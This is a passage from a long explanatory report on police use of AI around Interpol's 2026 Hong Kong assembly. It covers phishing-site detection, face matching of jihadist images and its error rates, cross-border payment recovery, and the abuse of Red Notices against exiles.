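Investigators could also test AI's role when an AI company shuts down a scam network's accounts, by checking whether the network's income falls compared with that of similar networks that kept their access. If income barely changes, either the network switched quickly to another model or AI was never essential to it. Police would need help from both the AI company and the firms that trace the money, because neither has all the data.

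Comparing countries by language could also help show how much fraud is due to AI. Fraudsters wrote passable English long before chatbots, but many wrote poor Finnish or Hungarian. If AI translation causes much new fraud, losses should have risen faster since 2022 in countries whose languages used to protect them than in English-speaking ones. Researchers would have to allow for changes in banking and in how victims report fraud. Surveys of the public would serve them better than police reports, because so many victims never go to the police.

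Arrest records could help show whether AI is bringing newcomers into crime or mainly helping established gangs. Newcomers are easier to catch, though, so the trend in their share of arrests over several years would be more informative than their share in any one year.

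## How police use AI to find scam sites and suspects

At the Hong Kong press conference, Interpol directors Neal Jetton and María del Carmen Muñoz González each gave an example of police using AI. Jetton cited Project RAPID, which Hong Kong police built to find fraudulent websites, and Rapidstrike, an Interpol operation that used it. Muñoz González cited the search of jihadist images by police from 11 countries. Both systems help officers check far more material than they could by hand, but mistakes can harm innocent people. A shop may go offline for a few days if RAPID wrongly flags its website, and a wrong face match in the image search can put an innocent person in a terrorism file.

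### From one web address to a batch of fake sites

Hong Kong police once had to follow up individual crime reports to find the servers behind a phishing campaign. Horest Au Yeung, a cybercrime officer in the force, describes the newer method in Interpol's undated feature *Fighting AI with AI*. A member of the public sends in a single web address, and a tool called RAPID helps officers check whether the site is part of a scam. RAPID then searches the internet for similar sites, such as those that look alike, share a server or date from about the same time.

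The system uses machine learning (software that learns from examples) and natural language processing (software that analyses text), according to *Project RAPID*, the Hong Kong Police Force's entry in the catalogue of a Geneva inventions fair. Both could help find phishing pages, which tend to repeat the same phrases and ask for the same details even when the gang changes the logo.

For example, a man in Kowloon might get a text message about an unpaid water bill and forward the link to the police. The page has the water department's logo and a form for card details. RAPID might find 40 near-copies of the page, including some that the gang hasn't sent to anybody yet. The police can then act on those before anyone falls victim to them, which they couldn't do when they waited for complaints.

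Each of the signs that Au Yeung mentions can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The page looks like a known phishing site | Gangs reuse the same design | It is the real page that the gang copied |
| It is on the same server as a known phishing site | Gangs often keep many sites in one place | Cheap hosting firms put hundreds of unrelated customers on one server |
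| It dates from about the same time | Gangs set up sites in batches | New businesses open every day |

The signs are much stronger evidence together. A page that imitates a bank's login form, shares a server with 30 known scams and went online the same afternoon as them is very likely to be fake. A florist's site that went online on that server the same afternoon has two of the three signs but is probably genuine.

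### Who takes the sites down

After RAPID finds scam sites, Au Yeung says, the police report the addresses to the service providers concerned and ask them to take the sites down. The company that hosts a site can remove it for everybody, whereas an internet provider that blocks the address protects only its own customers.

Hong Kong police have no authority over a host in another country, so they need help from abroad. Under the plan for the first round of Rapidstrike, which began in April, Hong Kong police would send RAPID's data to Interpol's Cybercrime Intelligence Unit. Analysts there would turn it into Cyber Activity Reports and send these to any member country where similar threats had appeared or seemed likely. The police in that country could then approach the host or open their own investigation.

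Those extra steps take time, and a phishing site can do most of its damage quickly. In the invented example below, a site steals 100 people's card details if nobody removes it.

| When the host removes the site | Victims before removal | Victims spared |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 hours | 30 | 70 |
| After 24 hours | 85 | 15 |
| After a week | 100 | 0 |

A direct request to a host may help current victims more, while an Interpol report is more useful against a gang that keeps using the same servers. People also readily give away their details once they reach a fake page. In a recent simulation involving hundreds of Hong Kong organisations, more than one in eight employees clicked on a malicious link, and nearly half of those submitted personal data, the South China Morning Post reported.

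### What is known about RAPID's results

Neither Legal Daily nor Adam reports how many sites Rapidstrike blocked or how many countries took part. Interpol did publish totals for a different operation, Synergia III, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026 in 72 countries. Police took 45,000 IP addresses and servers offline and arrested 94 people, according to heise online's *Global Interpol sting against cybercrime*. They also identified more than 33,000 phishing and fraud sites in Macau alone.

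Hong Kong police counted more than 28,000 phishing websites in the first half of 2025, up 47% on a year earlier, according to TVB News' *HK recorded 8,142 cybersecurity incidents in Jan-June* (2025). Yet phishing cases fell by 60% that year, while losses more than doubled. The 2024 losses and both averages in this table are calculated from the police figures in the South China Morning Post.

| Phishing in Hong Kong | 2024 | 2025 |
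|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,731 | 1,093 |
| Total losses | About HK$52 million | HK$110 million |
| Average loss per case | About HK$19,000 | About HK$100,000 |

If police were removing sites before many people saw them, one would expect more sites and fewer cases. But police would also count more sites if better software found more of those that already existed. They offered another explanation for the trend, that criminals had moved from stealing card details to taking over victims' accounts. That change can let criminals earn more from fewer people, with or without RAPID.

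The threat data that the police collect is also a weak measure of crime, because a piece of intelligence may be a warning about an attempt that reached nobody. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Cybersecurity Report 2025* counts more than 421,000 pieces of intelligence about phishing aimed at the city, 27% of all threat intelligence about attacks on Hong Kong.

A better test of RAPID would be how long each site stayed up after the first report and how soon the gang opened a replacement. If a gang can copy its page to a new address in ten minutes, the police could count ten removals in a day even though the scam was offline for less than two hours. The gang's use of AI makes this more likely, because software can write and vary the replacement pages.

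The number of sites police wrongly reported is just as important. To use invented figures, if RAPID were right about 99.5% of 30,000 sites, the list would still include 150 innocent ones. A florist whose site goes offline the week before Mother's Day could lose a good part of the year's income. She would need to know who had reported her site and get a quick answer from the hosting company or the police.

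Interpol works closely with the Hong Kong police, so its praise for Rapidstrike is not an independent evaluation. Raymond Lam, who heads the force's cybercrime bureau, became chair of Interpol's cybercrime expert group in 2025, and Jetton contributed a line about the two bodies' joint work to the bureau's annual report. This cooperation may well make Rapidstrike more effective, but someone not involved in it should count the system's mistakes.

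### How police searched 108,076 faces

The counter-terrorism search, Operation Shams II, brought 28 officers and experts to Tunis from 1 to 5 June 2026. According to Interpol's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026), they used AI, starting with pictures and videos that jihadist groups had published.

| Step | Who or what did it | Result |
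|---|---|---|
| Extract faces from the published material | Officers, with AI agents and scripts automating part of the collection | 108,076 face images |
| Remove duplicates and poor images | AI agents and AI-written scripts | 6,362 face images |
| Compare the faces with stored ones | Interpol's Facial Recognition System | Possible matches |
| Check the output | Trained officers and analysts | 126 people identified by September |

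The 6,000 images that Muñoz González mentioned are evidently these 6,362, which were the faces that were clear enough to search for and not duplicates. Legal Daily's wording, that police "identified 6,000 images and 126 people" with links to terrorism, could be misread to mean that all 6,000 showed terrorists. Iraq's National Central Bureau also supplied a large set of intelligence on terrorism suspects, which added hundreds more images.

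An AI agent is a program that can carry out several steps of a task by itself, such as opening a page, saving the pictures and moving to the next page. The scripts were short programs that AI had written. *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics* (Burt, 2026) describes the removal of duplicates as "biometric", meaning that the software compared faces. It could therefore recognise the same man in two different videos, which a comparison of files would have missed.

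People couldn't have done that step by hand in five days, because finding every duplicate among 108,076 images would have taken about 5.8 billion pairwise comparisons. Checking the 6,362 remaining faces was more manageable. At five minutes per face, 28 officers would have needed about 19 hours each.

Interpol has used the matching system since 2016, according to PCWPlus' *Az Interpol AI segítségével azonosított be 126 terroristát*, so it predates the current AI boom by several years. Such a system turns a face into a list of numbers, compares them with the numbers for each stored face and returns the closest candidates. The newer AI reduced the set of images to a size that could be searched. It may also have discarded useful ones, because a suspect who appears only in blurred footage would not have passed the quality check.

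### Suspects, fighters or terrorists

Descriptions of the 126 people vary. Adam calls them "potential foreign terrorists", while Legal Daily describes them as people involved in terrorist activity, which sounds more certain. *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images* (Amir, 2026) uses "terrorists" in its headline but "suspected terrorist fighters" in its summary. Interpol itself referred to suspects in its headline, but stated in the text that the operation had identified 126 "Foreign Terrorist Fighters", a term for people who travel abroad to join or train with a terrorist group.

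People identified by face matching are best called suspects, because a correct match shows that the person in a video is the person in a police file but doesn't show what they were doing there. Jihadist videos show fighters, but also sometimes prisoners, hostages and villagers ordered by the fighters to attend a rally. Someone has to watch the scene, find out why the person is in the file and look for other evidence.

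At least some of the 126 suspects were probably in police files before the operation, since Interpol expects the matches to "enrich existing intelligence on suspects", such as their possible locations and contacts. The figure is therefore probably not a count of newly discovered terrorists. A new picture of a known suspect can still be very useful, for example if it shows that he was in a particular town last spring.

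The 126 also don't measure the system's success rate. They are about 2% of 6,362, but some may have come from the Iraqi images, and many of the other faces may belong to people who aren't in any police database. In September, the police still had thousands of images to process.

Muñoz González linked the same operation to the alleged plot against a school in Southeast Asia, but neither Legal Daily nor Adam explains how a search for faces in propaganda led police to the group accused of planning it. An officer may have come across the group's account while collecting images, or one of the matches may have pointed to a member. Neither report names the school, the country or a suspect. The case is still under investigation, so it is too early to credit AI with preventing an attack.

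### Why most matches can be wrong

When real suspects are rare, most of the people flagged by face recognition can be innocent, a problem it shares with the classifiers that look for terrorist uploads. In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000 people that includes 100 suspects, a system that identifies 99% of the suspects and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 suspects and 999 innocent people. Only 99 of its 1,098 matches, or about 9%, would be right.

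The chance that a person the system flags is a suspect depends on how common suspects are, as well as on how often the system is wrong. An officer who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily overlook this and think that a flagged person is 99% likely to be a suspect. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Suspects among 100,000 people | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are right |
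|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

The first row is like a camera that scans everyone at a railway station. People who appear in jihadist videos are much more likely than railway passengers to be in a terrorism file, so Shams II was probably closer to the last row, which counts in the operation's favour.

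The risk of error came mainly from the number of comparisons. Suppose the police compare 6,362 faces with a database of 100,000 people, and the system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The search would involve about 636 million comparisons and produce about 636 false matches. With one error in every 100 million comparisons, it would produce about six. Doubling the database would double the number of false matches, even if the software's error rate stayed the same.

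### How accurate face recognition is

Face recognition works very well on good photographs. In 2018, the best program tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches of a database with portraits of millions of people. Most of the pictures were clear and showed people facing the camera. A fighter in a propaganda video may be looking sideways, wearing a scarf or standing in the dark, so the 2018 result is little help in estimating how often police can identify him.

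Face recognition error rates also differ between ethnic groups. In 2019, NIST found that many programs wrongly matched two different people more often if they were Asian or African American than if they were white, commonly by a factor of 10 to 100. The gap varied greatly between programs and tended to be smaller in the most accurate ones. Newer programs are better, but a police force still has to test the one it uses on faces like those it will search for, because an average error rate could hide a much higher one for North Africans or Southeast Asians.

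### Testing the reply that a match is only a lead

Police usually answer such worries by saying that a match is a lead for a person to check, not proof. Interpol answers similarly for Shams II, saying that trained officers and analysts reviewed the AI's output under Interpol's Rules on the Processing of Data. This is a good answer if the review removes most of the errors.

In the hypothetical crowd, the system produced 99 correct matches and 999 wrong ones. A reviewer then compares the photographs in each match and, in both cases below, keeps 95% of the correct ones.

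| Reviewer | Right matches kept | Wrong matches kept | Share right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rejects 95% of wrong matches | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| Hurried, rejects half of them | 94 | 500 | 16% |

Even the careful reviewer leaves 50 innocent people on the list. A second, equally careful reviewer would reduce that to two or three if the two made independent mistakes. But their mistakes may not be independent, because the software picks out people who look alike, so its wrong matches are often ones that people also find hard to reject. A reviewer may also look less closely if they know that a colleague or a computer has already approved a match.

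A case in Detroit shows how the check can fail. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched a poor image from a shop's security camera with his driving-licence photograph. The report carried a warning that the match was only an investigative lead. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. The contractor picked Williams, who was innocent, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

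The detectives checked the lead only by getting a second opinion on the same image. The software had found a man who resembled the thief, so a person was likely to see the resemblance too. A phone record or a witness from the shop would have been a much better check. When the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a line-up held only because of one.

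Interpol's reviewers have more training than that contractor, and nothing published about Shams II suggests that police arrested the wrong person. But Interpol says police are using leads from the operation to support court proceedings, including a case against two suspects who were already in detention. If a match becomes part of the evidence against somebody, the defence needs to see the original image, the other candidates that the system returned and the reviewer's reasons for choosing one of them.

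Interpol is also adding the data to its databases. A border officer may later see that a traveller is linked to a jihadist video, but not how blurred the face was or how sure the reviewer was. If the record includes the image and clearly states that uncertainty, the officer can treat the link as a lead. Otherwise, the officer may mistake it for an established fact.

### Rules for police use of AI

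Interpol's Innovation Centre and UNICRI first published a toolkit on responsible AI for police in 2023. It is based on five principles: lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Police forces can use its questionnaires to judge whether they are ready for AI and what risks a particular system brings.

In a face search, minimising harm would mean deciding in advance what officers may do with an unconfirmed match. Human autonomy would require a reviewer with the time and authority to reject the software's matches. For fairness, the force would need to know the error rates for different groups of people, and for good governance, it would need a record of who approved each match. These demands are sensible, but the toolkit is guidance, so a force can fill in the questionnaire, find a serious risk and still buy the system unless its national law forbids that.

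Interpol's data rules are stronger because they govern what countries may put into its databases and how they may use that data, but they don't cover searches that national police forces run on their own computers.

Countries also have to decide in law how far police may copy criminals' methods. Pei Ling Li, Interpol's head of cyber strategy, says in *Fighting AI with AI* that police can use AI in similar but legal ways, including to lure criminals with "our own social engineering techniques", meaning tricks that get people to reveal something. An AI decoy posing as a scam victim might talk somebody into a crime they would not otherwise have committed, and courts in some countries would then throw out the case.

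In May 2026, Hong Kong police opened a laboratory with Cyberport, a technology park, where engineers are developing software to detect deepfakes and verify account holders' identities, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Building a smart policing ecosystem together to lead future enforcement technology*. The force has also added AI risk ratings to Scameter+, its fraud-warning service for the public. Banks use Scameter data when they open accounts and monitor payments, which should help them catch the borrowed accounts that scammers depend on. But the data could also lead a bank to turn away an honest customer whose account number somebody reported by mistake.

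A person with a false match in a terrorism database may not find out until an officer stops them at an airport, whereas the florist notices when her website disappears and the customer knows that the bank has refused him.

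## How police share alerts across borders, and how the system is abused

The server behind a phishing site in Hong Kong may be in Brazil, and the victims' money may end up in Oman. Police in different countries therefore need ways to reach one another, and the AI resolution relies mainly on Interpol's existing channels. Members can use them to warn one another about a new criminal method, ask about a suspect's property or try to stop a payment. Some governments have also used Interpol's alerts to pursue critics who had fled abroad.

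### Warnings about new methods

Suppose police in Chile arrest a gang that cloned head teachers' voices and phoned parents to demand urgent fees. A detective writes down how the gang chose the families, what the callers said and where the money went. Chile's National Central Bureau sends this description to Interpol's General Secretariat and asks for a Purple Notice. Interpol's Notices and Diffusions Task Force checks that the request follows Interpol's rules, and the Secretariat then publishes the alert to all members. Police in Peru can use it to warn schools, but they don't have to act on it.

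Purple Notices cover all kinds of crime. Interpol describes one about smugglers in Kenya who packed more than 5,000 live ants into test tubes and syringes, and another about a fake pregnancy belly full of cocaine in Colombia. When it gave these examples, Interpol had published 25 Purple Notices in 2026, and 820 from all years were still active. Red Notices are far more common: Interpol issued 19,568 in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2015, according to *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

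Security on Screen's *INTERPOL Focus* reports that Interpol warned police about scam centres with a Purple Notice and later with an Orange Notice, which is for serious threats to people's safety. A similar warning about voice cloning could help a police force that has never seen a case. A chatbot can reword a gang's messages in seconds, so the warning would stay useful for longer if, instead of quoting them, it described the parts of the fraud that AI changes least, such as the demand for secrecy and the borrowed bank accounts.

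Purple Notices are also among the alerts least open to political misuse, because they deal with patterns of conduct rather than individuals, as Red Notice Monitor points out. But India's first Purple Notice, in August 2025, concerned alleged money-laundering methods involving a named trading company.

### Tracing criminal assets

Countries use Silver Notices to ask where somebody's criminal assets are. Italy's bureau requested the first one when Italian police were looking for the property of a senior mafia member. Red Notice Monitor reported during the pilot scheme that Interpol checks whether each request contains enough information for other countries to act on, complies with the organisation's rules, and meets the special conditions for Silver Notices. A country can instead send a Silver Diffusion to only the countries it chooses, and Interpol reviews that too.

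Police in other countries then look for the assets and reply. In the Italian case, they found assets worth more than $1.7 million in Brazil, including cash, property, vehicles and cattle, according to INTERPOL's *Silver Notice*. The police and courts of the two countries, not Interpol, work out how to freeze the assets, confiscate them and send them back.

INTERPOL reported in 2026 that 81 countries had joined the pilot and that more than 200 active requests covered a total of $2.2 billion. Police had traced or identified just over $40 million, or about 2% of that. The true figure may be higher, because many of the requests were recent and countries sometimes reply to each other directly. Even after police trace money, much remains to be done before its owner gets it back.

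The Silver Notice may help fraud victims, as the legislator Chan Hak-kan hopes, if a gang has used their money to buy a flat, but it is much less useful for a payment made yesterday. A fraudster can empty a bank account in an afternoon, while in one of Interpol's success stories, Australian police took just under a month to find a quarter of the missing public funds.

### A payment from Singapore to Oman

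In 2022, Interpol launched a separate system for recent payments, called Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP). Police in one country use it to ask police in another to stop a transfer before the recipient can withdraw or move the money. It covers cryptocurrency as well as bank transfers.

In April 2026, a commodity trading firm in Singapore fell for an email that seemed to come from one of its suppliers. The fraudsters had swapped two letters in the supplier's domain name. The firm sent $6.6 million to an account in Oman.

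| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 April | The firm's staff received the false email |
| By 30 April | The firm made the payment |
| 30 April | The firm reported the fraud to the police |
| By 5 May | Police had recovered more than $6.6 million |

The Anti-Scam Centre of Singapore's police worked with the bank HSBC and Oman's National Central Bureau, part of the Royal Oman Police. Emirati authorities also helped, according to Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over Usd 6.6 Million* (2026). Singapore's police had no power over an Omani account, so they needed authorities in Oman to have the money held. Interpol's network let them ask within days, without first sending a formal court-to-court request.

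Holding money is easier than returning it. A bank can block an account provisionally while the police check the victim's story. Somebody has to be satisfied that the money belongs to the victim before it can be sent back, and the account holder may dispute that. In this case, the whole process took five days at most.

INTERPOL's description of I-GRIP gives no deadline for a request. In practice, a request can work only while the money is still in an account that the police can identify. The FBI's similar scheme for international transfers has long required a report within 72 hours. The Singapore firm would have met that deadline, because it went to the police within two days of receiving the false email.

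Police can sometimes recover money after longer delays, and they have recovered much larger sums. Another commodity firm in Singapore reported a fraud on 23 July 2024, and by 3 August police had recovered more than $40 million with help from Interpol and Timor-Leste, according to Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over Usd 40 Million* (2024). INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* reports that in 2025 a South Korean steel company noticed forged shipping documents and got back $3.91 million from an account in Dubai.

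Police chose to publicise these successes, and in each one a company had lost a large sum. The $3,000 a pensioner loses to a romance scam is harder to recover. She may not discover the scam for weeks, and a foreign police force with hundreds of requests may well start with the cases involving millions.

The Omani case was part of Operation First Light, which ran from 15 January to 30 April 2026 in 97 countries and territories. Police intercepted $293 million and blocked 31,014 bank accounts, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). The $293 million includes money from raids and seizures as well as stopped payments. If the world loses $442 billion a year to fraud, as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates, police intercepted about 0.2% of what fraudsters took in those three and a half months.

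AI could make the payment system more important, because banks and police can stop a transfer without working out whether a person or a machine wrote the email. But if AI produces many more frauds, officers will have more stop requests to handle in the same few hours.

### Other routes between police forces

Hong Kong's police take part in FRONTIER+, a platform that lets 13 jurisdictions share intelligence in real time and intercept money, according to UNB's *2026 INTERPOL General Assembly to be held in Hong Kong* (2026). Anti-scam centres can contact one another directly. In one case, Singapore's centre asked its Hong Kong counterpart for help, and police seized more than $11.1 million from bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, the Singapore Police Force (2026) reported. Singapore's police also arrested two people who had helped open a company account for the money.

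A direct call between specialists is probably quicker than a message through two national bureaus, but it works only among the 13. The routes also overlap. The Omani recovery appears in both the Singapore police's report on a FRONTIER+ operation and Interpol's report on First Light, so adding up the two operations' results would count the same $6.6 million twice.

China's international alliance against telecom fraud held its founding meeting on 10 September 2026. 奚 and 肖 present it as a way for China and other countries to tackle such fraud together, but they don't list its members or explain how one member would ask another for help. Many of the victims and many of the gangs are Chinese, so an alliance could achieve a good deal through ordinary police work. It will be just as important whether members can refuse a political request or complain to an outside body.

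The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, is a treaty, so unlike Interpol's resolutions it would bind the countries that join. They must criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud, and help one another collect electronic evidence. INTERPOL's *Resolución n.° 3* (2025) lists the articles that recognise Interpol's role. For example, countries may send extradition and legal assistance requests through Interpol's channels, and use its existing networks for the round-the-clock contact points that the treaty requires. Interpol's members voted 134 to none, with five abstentions, to encourage ratification.

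The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. It was probably still short of that number in December 2026, since countries often take years to ratify such treaties. The European Union moved closer to joining on 20 May, when the European Parliament's resolution *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2026) gave the consent that the EU needs before it can conclude the agreement.

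Once the convention is in force, it could help with AI-enabled fraud, even though it isn't about AI. A Kenyan detective who wanted chat records from a company in another member country would have a legal basis for the request. The receiving country would still apply its own law and could refuse.

### What AI developers can report

An AI company may know about a fraud before any victim does. Software flags an account producing hundreds of love letters, an employee looks at the conversations, and the company closes the account. The company can then warn other firms or send what it knows to the police. Other firms can also alert the AI company. OpenAI's case against the scam network near Poipet began with a tip from WhatsApp.

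American law requires online services to report child abuse images they find to a national clearing house, which passes the reports on to police around the world. There is no comparable international system for fraud or terrorism that an AI developer finds in its users' chats. The company has to decide which cases are serious enough to report and which of 196 countries' police should receive them, often without knowing the user's real name or location.

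A low threshold for reporting chatbot conversations to police would send them many from innocent people, such as novelists asking about poison or bank staff asking how scams work, while a high threshold would miss scammers whose individual requests look harmless, such as a request to translate "good morning, did you sleep well?"

The local police may sometimes be the wrong people to tell about the misuse of an AI system. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had misused Claude. A developer that reported such an operation to the Chinese police would be unlikely to get a useful answer.

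When a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no conversations to report and no account to close. If the gang rents computers instead, the rental company may have payment details but will rarely examine what the customer is doing.

### How a Red Notice can hurt an innocent person

A Red Notice is a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone so that the requesting country can seek extradition. It isn't an international arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal effect to give it. In some countries, a match at passport control is enough for police to detain a traveller.

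Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist from China, was flying from Istanbul towards Amsterdam in July 2021, hoping to claim asylum. Police detained him at Casablanca airport because of a Red Notice that China had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice in August, apparently after receiving new information, according to *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026).

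Morocco kept Hasan in jail anyway. Interpol had taken about two weeks to react, but its rules could not make Morocco release him. Morocco's highest court approved his extradition, and in July 2024 the UN Committee against Torture found that handing him over would breach the treaty against torture. Morocco released him in February 2025, 43 months after his arrest, as Keith and Davies (2026) recount in *The Red Notice Trap*. He now lives in Canada.

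An alert can also serve as a bargaining tool. In March 2021, French police detained a Singaporean businessman, known as H, in Bordeaux. According to Keith and Davies, a senior Hong Kong national security official told him in recorded phone calls that his Red Notice would disappear if he went back. The offer suggests that the notice was not simply a means of catching a criminal. A French court refused to extradite him.

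Figures from China's anti-corruption agency suggest that few people return by extradition. Over its first ten years, Operation Sky Net, a campaign to bring back fugitives, reached into more than 120 countries and returned 14,048 people to China. Foreign authorities extradited just 79 of them. The others include people who were deported and people who went home after what the authorities call persuasion. Some were probably ordinary criminals who gave up. But putting pressure on a suspect's relatives doesn't require a foreign judge's approval, and a Red Notice adds to the pressure by making travel risky for the suspect.

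Besides China, lawyers who spoke to Tatlow accused Russia, Mexico, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates of abusing the system. *Transnational repression* (2026), an overview by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, warns that states increasingly cooperate to hunt down exiles and use agreements on fighting crime against them. A witness told a British parliamentary committee that Red Notices were "the sniper rifle of autocrats", EIN reports.

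### Articles 2 and 3 and the people who apply them

Two articles of Interpol's Constitution are supposed to prevent this. Article 2 requires police cooperation to stay within each country's laws and the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 3 forbids Interpol from taking part in any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character.

Article 3 is easy to apply when a country asks for the arrest of a man accused only of insulting its president. It is harder to apply when a former minister joins the opposition and prosecutors then accuse him of stealing public money. He may be innocent, guilty, or guilty of something that his loyal colleagues also did. Interpol decides whether the case is mainly political or mainly an ordinary crime by looking at the facts behind the charge, the person's position, the country that sent the request and the general context.

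The task force carries out this check before it publishes a notice, and has to rely largely on information from the requesting country. A government that wants to silence someone won't say so. If it charges a dissident with fraud, the file looks like thousands of others. The dissident usually can't respond, because they don't yet know about the request.

People who do find out can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent seven-member body. It can order Interpol to delete a notice, and Interpol has to obey. The Commission deleted H's data in January 2022, ten months after police detained him. Under the statute that took effect in 2017, the Commission has nine months to decide on a deletion after it finds a complaint admissible.

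A person who expects a notice against them can also write to the Commission in advance and ask Interpol not to process it. Red Notice Monitor calls this the most effective step a person at risk can take. Its editors are lawyers who sell that service, but the advice is sensible, because the request gives reviewers the person's account before they decide. It doesn't help people who have no lawyer or don't know that their government is pursuing them.

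Tatlow and Feng note that in 2015 Interpol began to apply rules meant to shield recognised refugees from the countries they fled. Those rules probably did little for Hasan when it mattered, because he was still on his way to ask for asylum.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the Silver Notice. Carla Delle Donne, who leads the task force's work on it, says Interpol reviews all Silver requests by the same robust legal principles. Ben Keith, a British barrister who represents people subject to Interpol alerts, told Tatlow that it involves fewer checks than a Red Notice and is easier to get and harder to remove. Both may be right, if the task force applies the same principles but with a lower threshold. Keith supports the notice as a tool against crime, but fears that banks will freeze or close a dissident's accounts long before the Commission decides. Although Singapore's police recovered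 a payment in days, a journalist whose savings are wrongly frozen because of an alert may have to live without them for months.

### How broad laws could extend the problem

The AI resolution adds no offence to any country's criminal code, but it could encourage more alerts about cybercrime and terrorism, both of which governments can define broadly. A state that already charges its critics with terrorism could add that they used a chatbot, which would make a political prosecution sound modern and technical.

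The UN convention raises the same issue, because its rules on evidence apply to any serious crime, not just cybercrime. It defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Fraud and murder qualify in most countries. Spreading "false information" about the army also qualifies in Russia, which first proposed the convention and punishes that offence with up to 15 years in prison. Sedition qualifies in Hong Kong, where the maximum sentence is seven years.

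Under the convention, a country can refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish somebody for their political opinions, and it can usually refuse if the act isn't a crime under its own law. These safeguards should protect an exile whose data is in a country with independent courts and officials who read requests carefully, but they do little if that country is hostile to the same dissidents.

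Interpol's own AI tools may complicate the reviews. In 2025 Interpol announced Nexus, a messaging platform that uses AI to organise police information, and AVA, an AI assistant that translates and summarises documents. Interpol can check a notice that a country submits as a finished text, but Red Notice Monitor argues that it will be very hard to ensure that every AI summary of Interpol's data complies with Articles 2 and 3. For instance, a summary could omit that a court in another country found the charges political, and a border officer in a hurry might read only the summary. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

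### The dispute over Hong Kong

Keith and Davies count 34 people abroad for whom Hong Kong has issued national security warrants and offered bounties since July 2023. The city has also cancelled passports and pressured relatives. The assembly brought hundreds of foreign police officers to Hong Kong, the city that some of the people wanted by its police had most reason to avoid.

Hong Kong has a sub-bureau of China's National Central Bureau rather than its own Interpol membership, so its requests go through the same office as Beijing's. A request that openly cited a national security offence should fail under Article 3. Keith and Davies worry more about requests that look ordinary. They ask foreign governments not to treat the presence of overseas judges on Hong Kong's top court as proof that a request has been through a fair process.

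Opponents of the venue protested before the assembly opened. The Hong Kong Committee in Norway addressed an open letter, *Åpent brev*, to Norway's justice ministry and police directorate. An Interpol source told Tatlow and Feng that members vote on the location as a matter of procedure and that the vote is not an endorsement of the host's policing. That describes the rules fairly, but hosting also gives a government publicity, and Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, used the occasion to promote the city's approach to policing.

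Lee told delegates that Interpol's Rapidstrike operation had taken down or blocked more than 50,000 phishing links, over 70% of them before criminals could use them. He called this "turning reactive investigation into proactive disruption". Tatlow and Feng point out that in mainland China, acting early can mean intervening against people whom the police merely suspect. Blocking a fake bank page before anyone sees it is clearly a good idea, and a mistaken block loses a website's owner some business. Detaining somebody for what they might do takes away their liberty, and nobody can show afterwards that the person would have committed no crime.

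China's Ministry of Public Security also funded First Light, the Interpol operation that included the Omani case. The operation helped fraud victims in Singapore and elsewhere, and funding it doesn't get China a Red Notice. But Interpol depends on members to fund its projects, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those that do.

### The election to the Commission

All seven seats on the Commission were up for election in Hong Kong. Countries nominate the candidates and the General Assembly chooses among them, so governments that send abusive requests have a say in who reviews complaints about them. Each country, including China, has one vote, but China and its allies could campaign for friendly candidates, and nearly 400 bilateral meetings gave every country many chances to do so.

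Keith and Davies had asked democracies to agree beforehand on a slate of clearly independent candidates. They also warned against treating a smooth election as proof of the host's good conduct. 奚 and 肖 don't mention the election in their round-up of the assembly's results for Xinhua, which suggests it received little public attention compared with the Silver Notice.

The new Commission's decisions will matter more than who its members are. If it deletes notices from powerful countries about as often as the old one did in similar cases, the fears about Hong Kong will look exaggerated. Outsiders will struggle to make that comparison unless the Commission publishes enough about its decisions, including which country made each request.

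The Marrakech assembly also adopted changes to the Commission's statute, and a wider review of the rules continues. In July 2026, Interpol invited civil society groups to contribute to the review (*Call for contributions from Civil Society*, 2026). This counts in Interpol's favour, although it hasn't committed to following their advice by inviting it.

### Interpol's reply and the missing figures

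Interpol told Tatlow that it carefully reviews every Red Notice request and looks at a case again when new information arrives. It says the notices regularly lead to the arrest of murderers and other serious criminals. Euronews (2023) published a defence of the system on the grounds that even a dictatorship can make a legitimate request. Refusing all requests from dictatorships would have blocked the first Interpol notice on Osama bin Laden, which Libya under Muammar Gaddafi requested in 1998, less than five months before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa.

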